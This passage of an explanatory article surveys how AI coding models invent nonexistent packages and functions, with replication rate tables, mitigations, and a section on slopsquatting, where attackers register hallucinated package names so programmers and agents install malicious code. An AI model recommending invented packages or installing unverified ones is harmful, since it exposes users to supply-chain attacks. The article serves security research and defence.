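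Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% of names were one or two changes away, while 48.6% needed six or more. Packages since deleted from PyPI account for only 133 of the 76,489 distinct names. Confusion between programming languages is a better explanation for some names, since 8.7% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages.

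### The 2026 replication

One might expect newer models to invent fewer packages, since they have better training data and do far better on coding tests. In April 2026, the independent researcher Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 replies for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures, including a range of 4.62–6.10% that many web pages still quote.

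| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Replies with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

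Between 1 in 20 and 1 in 28 package references named a package that does not exist, and between 1 in 30 and 1 in 47 replies contained at least one such reference. The differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini in the per-reference rate are small enough to be due to chance.

In one case, a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for code to set up OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for monitoring software, and the model's code loaded part of the toolkit from `@opentelemetry/auto`, a package that does not exist. The next line loaded `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does exist, so the invented name looks like a shortened version of a real one. Nobody outside the project can exploit this mistake, because npm reserves names beginning with `@opentelemetry/` for the project's developers.

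#### Refusals and GPT-5.4-mini

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst mention-level rate in the table and the best generation-level rate. The two rankings differ largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Without refusals, about 3.1% of its replies contained an invented package, which would put it in the middle, behind Haiku (2.4%) and DeepSeek (2.7%) but ahead of Sonnet (3.4%) and Gemini (3.7%). Most of the remaining difference comes from how many packages each model names. Gemini named about 0.9 per answered prompt and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.7, so Gemini had more chances to get one wrong.

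Some of GPT-5.4-mini's refusals may have been sensible answers, because Churilov counts any empty reply or "none" as a refusal, and Spracklen and colleagues had told their models to answer "None" when a question needed no code. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the results may not apply to normal use.

#### Why the rates fell by a fifth

Earlier versions of the paper compared the models' output with lists of packages from 2025. For version 4, Churilov checked every candidate name against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if all the checks agreed. Churilov also looked up when each existing package was created, and still counted a name as invented if somebody had registered the package after the model wrote its name.

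These checks, together with some other corrections, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented references fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

| Reason for removing a reference | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct import whose module name differs from the package name | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 44 |
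| Existence unclear | 11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

Most of the correction therefore came from module names, and less came from out-of-date lists. Churilov identified the module names using a public table of about 1,157 common ones, so rarer names probably still inflate the Python rates a little. The program also missed some ways of installing packages, such as listing them in a requirements file, which has the opposite effect.

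#### Have models improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared at the frontier. The first conclusion hides a difference between the languages. In Python, the three GPT models from 2024 had rates of 3.59–5.76%, and the five newer models have 4.38–5.95%, so there has been no improvement. In JavaScript, the range went from 4.00–8.65% to 1.67–2.93%. (Churilov compares the newer models' combined rates with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but that figure is for Python only. Pooling its two languages gives about 3.8%.)

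This reversed the two languages' 2024 ranking, in which JavaScript had the higher average rate. Churilov suggests that Python package names are harder to guess because they follow several conventions and often differ from the module names.

Much of the reversal may also come from the method. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, which gave nearly four references per code sample. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, which gave about 0.7 per reply. *Importing Phantoms* also used import statements, on models from the earlier period, and, like Churilov, found a higher average rate in Python (23%) than in JavaScript (15%). The effect of prompt type also reversed, which supports this explanation, since newer models seem unlikely to reverse both patterns for unrelated reasons. In 29 of the 30 tests from 2024, Stack Overflow questions led to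 more inventions than machine-written requests did, while Churilov found the opposite for all five models.

The data support the claim that models from early 2026 still invented a few percent of the packages they named, but don't establish a trend. Running the 2024 method on a newer model, or Churilov's method on an old one, would help settle whether there is one.

The conclusion about open models is based only on DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov notes that smaller or older open models may still have rates like those of 2024.

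There are other reasons to be careful with the new figures. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. The experiment also left out agents, which can search for a package or react to a failed installation. Two of the five models, Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, though Churilov calls all five "frontier". Stronger models than any of the five were public by December 2026. The rates for the best current systems could be quite different.

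### Names that several models invent

In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found 2,282 distinct names across the five newer models, and all five invented 104 of them (88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript). Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models.

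Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a real package. npm holds about 4.2 million packages, so short names are often one character away from a real one. Even so, the shared names are closer to real ones than the 2024 names, most of which were far from any real package.

Churilov suggests that different models settle on the same name partly because they train on similar public text, including tutorials and forum posts that call a package by its module name or a nickname. Shared naming conventions may also play a part, as they do with invented methods. Four of the shared names belong to Ember, a JavaScript framework. Ember's code includes modules with names like `@ember/service`, but these come inside its main package and nobody can install them separately. (Importing from `@ember/service` is correct in an Ember program, and Churilov corrected for module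 names only in Python, so some of these 148 references may not be errors at all.)

The overlap also varies between pairs of models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 distinct names and shared 344 of them, about a third. The average pair shared 22%. Churilov could not tell whether similar training data or similar naming habits caused the larger overlap.

Many of the shared names are useless to an attacker because the registries would reject them. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 JavaScript names. PyPI's security team said that 41 names from an earlier, longer Python list could be registered under its rules.

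### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models tend to invent. An attacker can find such names by asking a model many programming questions and checking which of the packages it recommends are missing from the registry. Once the attacker registers a name, a programmer who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's package instead of getting an error, and the attacker's code can run on the programmer's computer.

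The attack is cheap. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Churilov's experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees, and a much smaller one could be enough for an attacker.

#### The "huggingface-cli" test

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes the best-known test, by Bar Lanyado, a security researcher then at Lasso Security. Several models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool, but the correct command to install it was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name to see whether anyone would download it.

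According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), the security researcher Bar Lanyado created a package in December 2023 under a name that language models had invented. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Lanyado also found the wrong install command, which used the invented name, in the public code of several large companies. By February, it was in the instructions for one of Alibaba's research projects.

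Automated scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from them. This comparison doesn't show where people got the name `huggingface-cli`, which was also the command for running the real tool. A programmer could easily have guessed the wrong install command without a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads and says it is unclear whether generated code led to them. The test does show that a harmless-looking package with a plausible name can spread widely before anyone objects.

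Lanyado's post also reports that GPT-4 recommended an invented package in 24.2% of cases and Gemini Pro in 64.5%. Spracklen and colleagues note that their rates for the GPT models were several times lower. But the figures measure different things. The Register describes Lanyado's as shares of replies, while Spracklen and colleagues counted package references. Lanyado also included Go and .NET, where models invented many names that an attacker could not have registered.

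#### How many invented names get registered

About six months after the models produced the 2,282 invented names, Churilov found that people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. One was an npm package containing malware, which npm has since removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so they are not known to be attacks. Researchers and defenders also register such names. For example, Krishna and colleagues found a package in the Ruby registry with a warning in its description that people should have checked whether ChatGPT's code referred to something real.

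If attackers were systematically harvesting names from models, the 104 shared names would be the obvious ones to register first. Only one had been registered, and that package was empty. The registries' rules prohibit some of the others, but dozens were probably available.

In April 2026, Churilov mistakenly put the full list of shared names online, where it stayed until November. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names encourages attackers. Among comparable names, people registered 0 of the 87 on the list and 2 of the 101 that were not. This is only weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the test could reliably detect only an increase from about 1% to more than 10%, and one archive that held the list had just 20 downloads.

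Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the experiment, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed the malicious code. The attackers didn't necessarily get the names from a model, since they may have been imitating popular packages, as attackers often do. npm has put its own placeholders under its 13 names, which prevents new attackers from registering them. The headline rates of invented packages exclude these 13 names because the placeholders existed when the models suggested them.

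#### Reported attacks

Slopsquatting is hard to prove. An investigator would need evidence that models were inventing the name before the attacker registered it, and ideally that victims got the name from a model. The malicious npm package that Churilov found meets the first condition and is the clearest case so far, though Churilov does not claim to know why the attacker chose the name.

Security companies have reported larger cases with less evidence. *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's post for the company Aikido, describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a name that a model or a person could easily shorten. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February, and npm has since blocked it. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with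 the names".

In August 2026, attackers flooded npm with malicious packages that could steal data and take control of a computer. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846. Paul McCarty, a researcher who worked on the case, said that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 800 Malicious npm Packages Deliver Cross-Platform RAT and Infostealer* (2026). His statement leaves open whether models had anything to do with the names. A day later, the headline of Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) stated the link to AI hallucinations as fact. Thailand's cybersecurity agency instead described the names as imitations of popular packages, in ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found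 Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026). Somebody could test these explanations by asking models relevant programming questions and counting how many of the 846 names came up.

The same caution applies to an earlier campaign on npm. Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* attributes the campaign to slopsquatting and reports 86,000 downloads. The theft of credentials does not show how the attackers chose the package names, and the download count is weak evidence of how many people followed a model's advice.

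Invented names can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, a nonexistent npm package whose name blends two real ones, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Durnas traces the name to 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. Other programmers had copied the files, spreading the name to 237 code repositories. After Eriksen registered it, the package had a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions. When agents have permission to install packages, people lose a chance to notice the odd name. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers have since shown that they can use invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

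#### Why looking up the name is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, does not help once an attacker has registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues warn that tools that automatically compare a model's output with the registry fail for the same reason, and that an attacker can add convincing documentation and a fake project page.

A model can also recommend a real, harmless package that is wrong for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables, and its developer last updated it in 2012. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`. Studies that count only missing names leave this kind of mistake out of their rates.

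A better check is to find out who published the package and when, and whether the project's own documentation gives the same install command. Hugging Face's installation instructions would have revealed the problem with `huggingface-cli`, but a search on PyPI would have found Lanyado's package.

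## Functions, methods and parameters that do not exist

Invented functions are harder to count than invented packages, because the library they supposedly belong to usually exists. To check a call, a researcher has to know the library version in use, the parameters the function accepts in that version and, for a method, the type of object it is called on.

Each of these lines stops with an error:

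| Code | What is wrong | What works |
|---|---|---|
| `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | pandas has no function with this name | `pandas.read_json("data.jsonl", lines=True)` |
| `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The function exists, but the parameter does not | Removing the comments before calling `json.loads(s)` |
| `tf.Session()` | TensorFlow had this in version 1 but not in version 2 | Leaving the line out, since version 2 runs calculations without a session |

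The pandas and JSON examples come from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, and the TensorFlow example from Miranda-Pena and colleagues.

### Why a lookup is not enough

A name that doesn't exist in the current version of a library may have been valid in an older one, like the pandas method `append`. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give one example for each of the four Python errors they count as "imaginary features", and only one of the four was never valid. In that example, a model passed `suffixes`, a parameter of the pandas function `merge`, to `DataFrame`. Two others, `tf.Session` and `sklearn.externals.joblib`, worked in older versions of their libraries. The fourth, `numpy_indexed`, is a real package that was presumably not installed on the test computer.

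Models have trouble with new features too. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested whether models could adopt changes to libraries when the prompt described them. In one case, GPT-4o-mini used `unique_values`, a function recently added to the numerical library NumPy, as a variable name instead of calling it. Of the failures, 26.6% had wrong parameters, 16.4% used only the old form of a call, and 12.3% mixed old and new forms. Many of these errors come from out-of-date knowledge, and a count of nonexistent functions would include only some of them.

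Python adds a further difficulty because an object's type may be unknown until the program runs. The line `sales[col].merge(other)` works if `col` is a list of column names, because `sales[col]` is then a DataFrame, which has a `merge` method. It fails if `col` is a single name, because `sales[col]` is then a Series, which has no such method. The value of `col` may come from a file or a user. In languages such as Java, programmers declare most types in advance, so the compiler can reject a call to a missing method before the program runs.

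### Two ways to score a call

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, proposed two metrics for invented calls. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library or service offers to programmers.) The Micro Hallucination Number, or MiHN, is the average number of invented elements per call. The Macro Hallucination Rate, or MaHR, is the share of calls with at least one invented element:

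MiHN = total invented elements ÷ number of calls

MaHR = calls with any invented element ÷ number of calls

Suppose the elements are names and parameters, and a model writes four calls:

| Call | Invented elements |
|---|---|
| `sales.head(10)` | 0 |
| `sales.dropna(how="all")` | 0 |
| `sales.dropna(outliers=True)` | 1 (the parameter) |
| `sales.drop_outliers(column="price")` | 2 (the name and the parameter) |

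The MiHN is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and the MaHR is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. A function that doesn't exist arguably has no parameters to get wrong. If so, the last call has only one invented element and the MiHN drops to 0.5, but the MaHR stays at 50%. The MaHR is therefore easier to compare between studies. It is also the closest equivalent of the mention-level rate for packages.

Chen and colleagues tested six CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder models on 416 unfinished functions from recent Java projects. The models had to write the next call to a method defined elsewhere in the same project. Without extra help, their average MaHR was about 70% when the call came early in the function and 67% when it came late.

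These rates are high partly because the models saw only the unfinished function. In one case the correct call was `willReact()`, and a model guessed `isReacting()`, which follows Java naming conventions just as well. A human programmer who couldn't see the rest of the project would also have had to guess.

The metric also seems to count more than invented names. Chen and colleagues report how often the model's method name matched the one the developer used. In all 48 of their test results, this percentage and the MaHR add up to between 100% and 104%. If the MaHR counted only methods that don't exist, the sum should often be well below 100%, because a model sometimes picks a real method that is wrong for the task. So the MaHR probably counts nearly every wrong name as a hallucination.

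In a smaller study of a Huawei project, Chen and colleagues found an average rate of 12.75% for calls to public libraries and 85.25% for calls to the project's own code. The same caution applies to these numbers, but the gap is too large for the definition to explain easily. The gap probably reflects the weakness with private code that Gao and colleagues describe.

The CodeHalu scheme of Tian and colleagues sorts errors into four categories: mapping (confusing data types or structures), naming (using names or outside sources that don't exist), resource (exceeding limits such as memory) and logic (writing a program that does the wrong thing). Invented functions mostly belong under naming. According to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 confused data types or structures 10% of the time, and that its code conflicted with outside sources, such as imported modules,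 0.6% of the time.

### What static analysis catches

Static analysis checks code for errors without running it. For example, a checker that reads `cont = CountVectorizer()` can record that `cont` is a CountVectorizer, a tool for counting words. When a later line calls a method on `cont`, the checker looks for that method in a "type stub", a file listing what each part of a library contains, and reports an error if the method is missing.

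Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well this works on three sets of Python problems: DS-1000 (1,000 problems and 7 libraries), BigCodeBench (1,140 problems and 139 libraries) and the 550 problems in Odex that need a library. They tested Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small open models Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. The paper appeared in April 2026, but GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4 from 2023 and Claude 3 from early 2024.

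The paper's three main results are easy to misread because they are shares of different things:

| Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 8.1–40% used nonexistent library features | Responses, according to the abstract, but probably errors |
| Static analysis detected 14–85% | Programs that stopped with one of the four Python errors |
| Static analysis could at best detect 48.5–77% | 200 such failures per benchmark that people checked by hand |

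#### How often the models invented features

The abstract reports the 8.1–40% as a share of responses, but the paper's tables don't support this. In the tables, the four types make up 8.1–44.9% of *errors*. The tables give shares of responses only for the three small models, ranging from 5.4% to 22.2%.

The shares for the larger models can be estimated. On BigCodeBench, 20.4% of GPT-4's programs failed to run, and 36.6% of its errors were of the four types, which suggests that about 7.5% of its responses had such an error. The same multiplication reproduces the published figures for Gemma2 and Qwen3 on this benchmark, and gives about 2% for GPT-4 on DS-1000. Even these estimates are probably too high for invented features, because the four types of error can also have other causes.

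#### How many of them the tools found

The 14–85% range is for Pyright, the better of the two off-the-shelf checkers in the study. It flagged 85% of Claude 3's relevant failures on DS-1000 but only 14% of GPT-3.5's on BigCodeBench. The other checker, Mypy, flagged between 3% and 70%.

Flagging a program isn't the same as finding the problem in it. When people examined the 200 failures from each benchmark, they often found that the checkers had complained about something else:

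| Share of the hand-checked failures | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy or Pyright flagged the program | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| They flagged it for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| A static tool could in principle catch the problem | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

This also helps explain how Pyright could flag 85% in one test when the ceiling is 77%. In addition, the 85% is for one model, whereas the hand-checked failures came from four.

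Pyright also raises many false alarms. Of the GPT-3.5 programs it flagged on BigCodeBench, only 28% had an error. The paper reports almost perfect precision for invented features, but that figure seems to cover only programs that had already failed, where a false alarm is impossible.

#### What no static tool could catch

Some failures depend on information that is not in the code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe three kinds:

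- The error depends on the data. A filter may leave a table with no rows, or a column may turn out to contain both numbers and text.
- The request is ambiguous. Some BigCodeBench prompts mention a "dataset", and a model writes code for a pandas table when the test supplies a NumPy array. The methods in the code exist, but the array doesn't have them.
- The error is in the benchmark's own test code, so the model may have done nothing wrong.

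In the last two cases the model may have invented nothing. On BigCodeBench, unclear prompts and faulty or overly narrow tests caused about 52% of the hand-checked failures, which is roughly the share that static tools could not catch. The 48.5% ceiling may therefore reflect the benchmark's flaws more than the limits of static analysis. The ceiling is probably higher for names the model did invent.

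Other misses come from incomplete descriptions of the libraries. NumPy's `random.choice` accepts only a one-dimensional list of options, but its type stub doesn't record the number of dimensions, so neither checker flagged the error when a model passed it a list of pairs. More detailed stubs could let the checkers catch such errors.

#### Asking another model

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether each program would run. Its results varied even more than Pyright's. It caught 78% of Gemma2's relevant failures on DS-1000 but only 2% of Qwen3's on Odex.

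Newer models do better. *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven languages. The completions in each pair differ in a single method, parameter, variable or import, and the researchers ran both to confirm that one works and the other fails. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the working version and rejected the broken one in 92.1% of pairs, while the weakest of the eight models did so in 52.3%. Opus scored lower on imports, at 83.4%. The researchers chose pairs that had fooled earlier models, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

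### Preventing invalid names during generation

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing an invalid name in the first place. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used a version based on a grammar, meaning a set of rules for which text may follow which:

1. A program extracts the functions, parameters and constants of each library from its built-in documentation.
2. It turns them into rules. For example, after `np.`, the usual abbreviation for NumPy, only names that exist in NumPy may follow.
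3. Each time the model is about to add a token, a parser checks whether the rules allow it. If they don't, the software picks another token.

This requires control over how the software picks tokens, so the researchers could apply it only to the three open models.

It didn't work very well. The share of responses with one of the four errors fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in the other three. The largest drop was from 22.2% to 18.1%, for Gemma2 on BigCodeBench. The share of correct programs fell in six of the nine combinations, including all three for Qwen3, the strongest model. Responses also took about 12 seconds longer on average.

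The grammar applies only after the name or abbreviation of a library. It would block `pandas.drop_outliers`, but not `sales.drop_outliers(column="price")`, because nothing in the grammar identifies `sales` as a pandas table. Most method calls look like the second form.

A stricter grammar that recognised `sales` as a DataFrame could create a different problem. Once the model had written `sales.drop_`, the grammar would permit only `drop_duplicates`. The program would then run, remove repeated rows and leave the absurd prices in place. That is arguably worse than an invented method, which at least stops the program with an error.

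The paper's own example shows a mild version of this. A user wanted a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws a line to each data point. Without the grammar, the model wrote `plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)`, which failed. With the grammar, it used only valid parameters, but the plot was still not horizontal. (The paper calls `use_line_collection` imaginary, but the Matplotlib library did have this parameter until version 3.8.)

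Constrained decoding worked much better for Chen and colleagues. Their tool, MARIN, analyses the project to find which methods are valid at the point where the model will write a call. It adds these methods and an outline of related files to the prompt, then allows only tokens that continue a valid name. The MaHR fell from about 60–76% to 10–29%, depending on the model and the test.

Java probably helped, since its declared types make it easier to work out which methods an object has. The extra information in the prompt helped more than the constraint. When the model already had all that information, adding the constraint lowered the MaHR by only about 12 percentage points. This makes sense, because a model with `willReact()` in a list has less need to guess and can choose the method based on what it does.

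### Rare functions and the effect of documentation

If models invent names because they lack knowledge, they should do so more often for functions that rarely appear in training text. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks. Each requires a specific call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service, such as one that deletes a message from a queue.

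The researchers counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times and common if it appeared more than 100 times. To check a model's answer, they built a dummy function with the same name and parameters as the correct one and tested whether the model's call fitted it. Calls to real but wrong functions also failed this test, so the failure rate is higher than the rate at which models invented functions.

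GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 93.7% of tasks with common functions but only 38.6% of tasks with rare ones. For StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, the figures were 84.4% and 11.6%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Jain and colleagues then gave the model documentation. The model wrote a draft call, a search program used the draft to find a matching entry, and the model tried again with that entry in its prompt. The researchers set the search to find the right entry only half the time, since real searches are imperfect.

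| Valid calls by GPT-4o | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| Documentation every time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% |

Documentation helped with rare functions but did a lot of harm with common ones. GPT-4o could already call most common functions correctly, but it often got them wrong when given an entry for the wrong function. In tests with StarCoder2-3B, documentation stopped hurting performance on common functions only when the search found the right entry more than 80% of the time.

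The content of the entry also mattered. When the search always found the right function, giving StarCoder2-3B only the function's name raised valid calls from 41.8% to 52.7%. Adding the list of parameters raised the figure to 86.8%, so for this model much of the difficulty was in the parameters.

The "only when needed" method looks up documentation when the function in the draft doesn't exist or when the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 80%. GPT-4o's drafts triggered a lookup for 3.4% of common functions and 50.6% of rare ones. The method worked because, across several models, calls with low-probability names were more likely to be wrong. This is further evidence that models often have some signal of their own ignorance, about software as well as people and places.

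The method also did better on rare functions than supplying documentation every time, probably because GPT-4o could already call some of them correctly. The method added no documentation to those calls, which avoided the risk of supplying a wrong entry.

### What is known about newer models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a figure for how often the strongest models invent a function or parameter, either per call or per program. Several studies from 2026 come close to providing one.

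Fan and colleagues tested models from late 2025 in 200 three-turn programming conversations covering Python, R, Scala and Elixir. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any invented installation command, import, function or parameter.

| Model | Responses with an invention, all languages | Python only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 20.0% |
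| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 32.2% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 67.8% | 48.7% |

Invented function calls were more common than invented imports or installation commands, but the paper doesn't give a separate rate for each model. Long responses have more calls to get wrong, so the rate per call must be much lower than these percentages. Some questions also made invention more likely. One asked for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping servers in sync, and there may not be five. Another language model, GPT-5-mini with web search, graded the responses, and the main comparison with human graders used research questions instead of code.

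Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 open models for things that don't exist or can't be done. When the request named a nonexistent Java API, the models complied 33% of the time, and the five largest 15%. These rates are far lower than for nonexistent npm packages (94% and 87%). Java's standard library is heavily documented, which may make a nonexistent name easier for models to detect.

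The same study included 91 ordinary tasks that had a solution, and most of the newer models rarely invented anything on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a hallucination rate of 0% on these tasks and 53% on the impossible ones. In Fan and colleagues' conversations, the same model's rate was 67.8%, as the table shows. The studies used different definitions and graders, but the spread suggests that a single "hallucination rate" for a model means little without a description of the requests. Even on the ordinary tasks, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate on impossible requests, invented `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`, a method that Java's queues don't have. The name probably comes from another part of Java's standard library, where a real `shutdownNow` stops a group of running tasks.

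Other studies from 2026 measured something narrower or used older models. Erfanian and colleagues had 11 open models fill gaps in existing code, and 0.7–2.0% of the completions matched the kind of error the researchers had prepared. This is probably an underestimate, since a model could invent something else. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) examined calls to online services, which use addresses called endpoints in place of function names. The open models invented about 30% of endpoints, excluding models that mostly failed to produce valid code. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models answered 15 questions about existing code, and on average 58.3% of a model's answers included a false statement about the project or a library. These mistakes were in explanations, so they wouldn't stop a program from running.

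Direct measurement would not be very difficult. Researchers could give current models ordinary tasks in Java or another language with declared types, fix the version of every library, and use the compiler's errors to count calls to methods that don't exist. Dividing that count by the total number of calls would give a MaHR that covers only invented features. Checking each missing name against older versions of the library would then separate invented names from those that used to work.

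## What raises and lowers the rate in code

How often a model invents names in code depends on the request, what the model can look up, whether anything runs the code, and whether developers trained the model to avoid inventing names.

### The wording of the request

Real requests contain typing errors, vague descriptions and half-remembered names. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Library Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested how much these affect invented libraries. They added words that developers use on Stack Exchange forums, such as "lightweight" and "modern", and asked for libraries from particular years. They also misspelled real library names and told models to use libraries that did not exist. An online summary of the paper gives these maximum rates:

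| What the request contained | Share of tasks with a nonexistent library | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A one-letter typo, such as "panfas" for pandas | 25.86% | GPT-5-mini |
| A made-up library name | 99% | GPT-5-mini |
| A request for a library "from 2025" | 84.74% | GPT-4o-mini |

These are the worst results in each test, not averages. The last one is also uncertain, because elsewhere the summary gives 53.79% for the same model and phrase.

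The typo result is probably the most relevant to everyday use. Someone who types "panfas" almost certainly means pandas, yet GPT-5-mini used a misspelled name in up to a quarter of tasks. Made-up names are harder to judge because they might belong to a private library at the user's company. A model that uses one is not always wrong, though it could at least flag the name as unfamiliar. The open models that Dasu and colleagues tested also used made-up package names.

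According to the summary, asking for recent libraries raised the rate even when the training data should have covered them. GPT-4o-mini's training data could hardly have covered a library "from 2025", however, because OpenAI released the model in 2024.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of newness more directly, using GitHub repositories instead of packages. A repository's address contains its owner's name, which users often leave out, so the model has to supply it. The researchers asked six models, without tools, for the command to copy ("clone") each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time for five repositories from 2013–2018 and 92.4% of the time for ten from 2025. The old repositories were also far more popular, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Still, the few 2025 repositories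 whose owners a model got right were mostly created before that model's training cutoff.

Unusual requests may also raise the rate, though less sharply. In Churilov's experiment, 4.8–5.4% of package mentions were invented when another model had written the request, compared with 2.3–3.1% for Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests that the machine-written requests were less like the models' training text.

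### Supplying the real names

Private code is a harder case, because the model may never have seen any of the names. De-Hallucinator, a tool that Eghbali and Pradel (2024) present in *De-Hallucinator*, uses the model's wrong guess as a search query:

1. A program lists the project's functions, classes and attributes (values attached to an object).
2. The model makes a first attempt. In the paper's example, it has to sort documents by relevance and uses `x.score`, which doesn't exist.
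3. The program searches the list for names that resemble the attempt, and finds `relevance(document, keyword)`.
4. It adds this to the prompt as a comment, and the model tries again. The process can repeat, up to three times in the main tests.

In the example, the model then writes `relevance(keyword, doc)`. The paper marks this as correct, but the arguments seem to be in the wrong order. Both are text, so Python would not raise an error, and the search might return the wrong documents.

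Eghbali and Pradel tested De-Hallucinator on 440 Python tasks with four older code models. The share of calls that exactly matched the original code rose by 24–61%, but from a very low base, with the largest improvement from 8.3% to 13.4%. The base was low partly because they had removed tasks that the models could already do. The results also count De-Hallucinator's best attempt out of several, so some of the improvement may come from more tries.

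The main weakness was the search. In a hand-checked sample of 20 tasks per model, the correct code used 22–25 project functions, and the tool put at most six of them in the prompt. The first attempt often had too little in common with the correct code for the search to find them. The tool also can't find a function that nobody has written yet. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) notes that the tool relies on good descriptions of the project's functions.

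Newer agents can search a project repeatedly on their own. In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Pradel describes a bug-fixing agent that calls code search tools, and says this "has the nice benefit of also handling hallucinations". The benefit depends on the agent running a search.

### Searching the web and the registry

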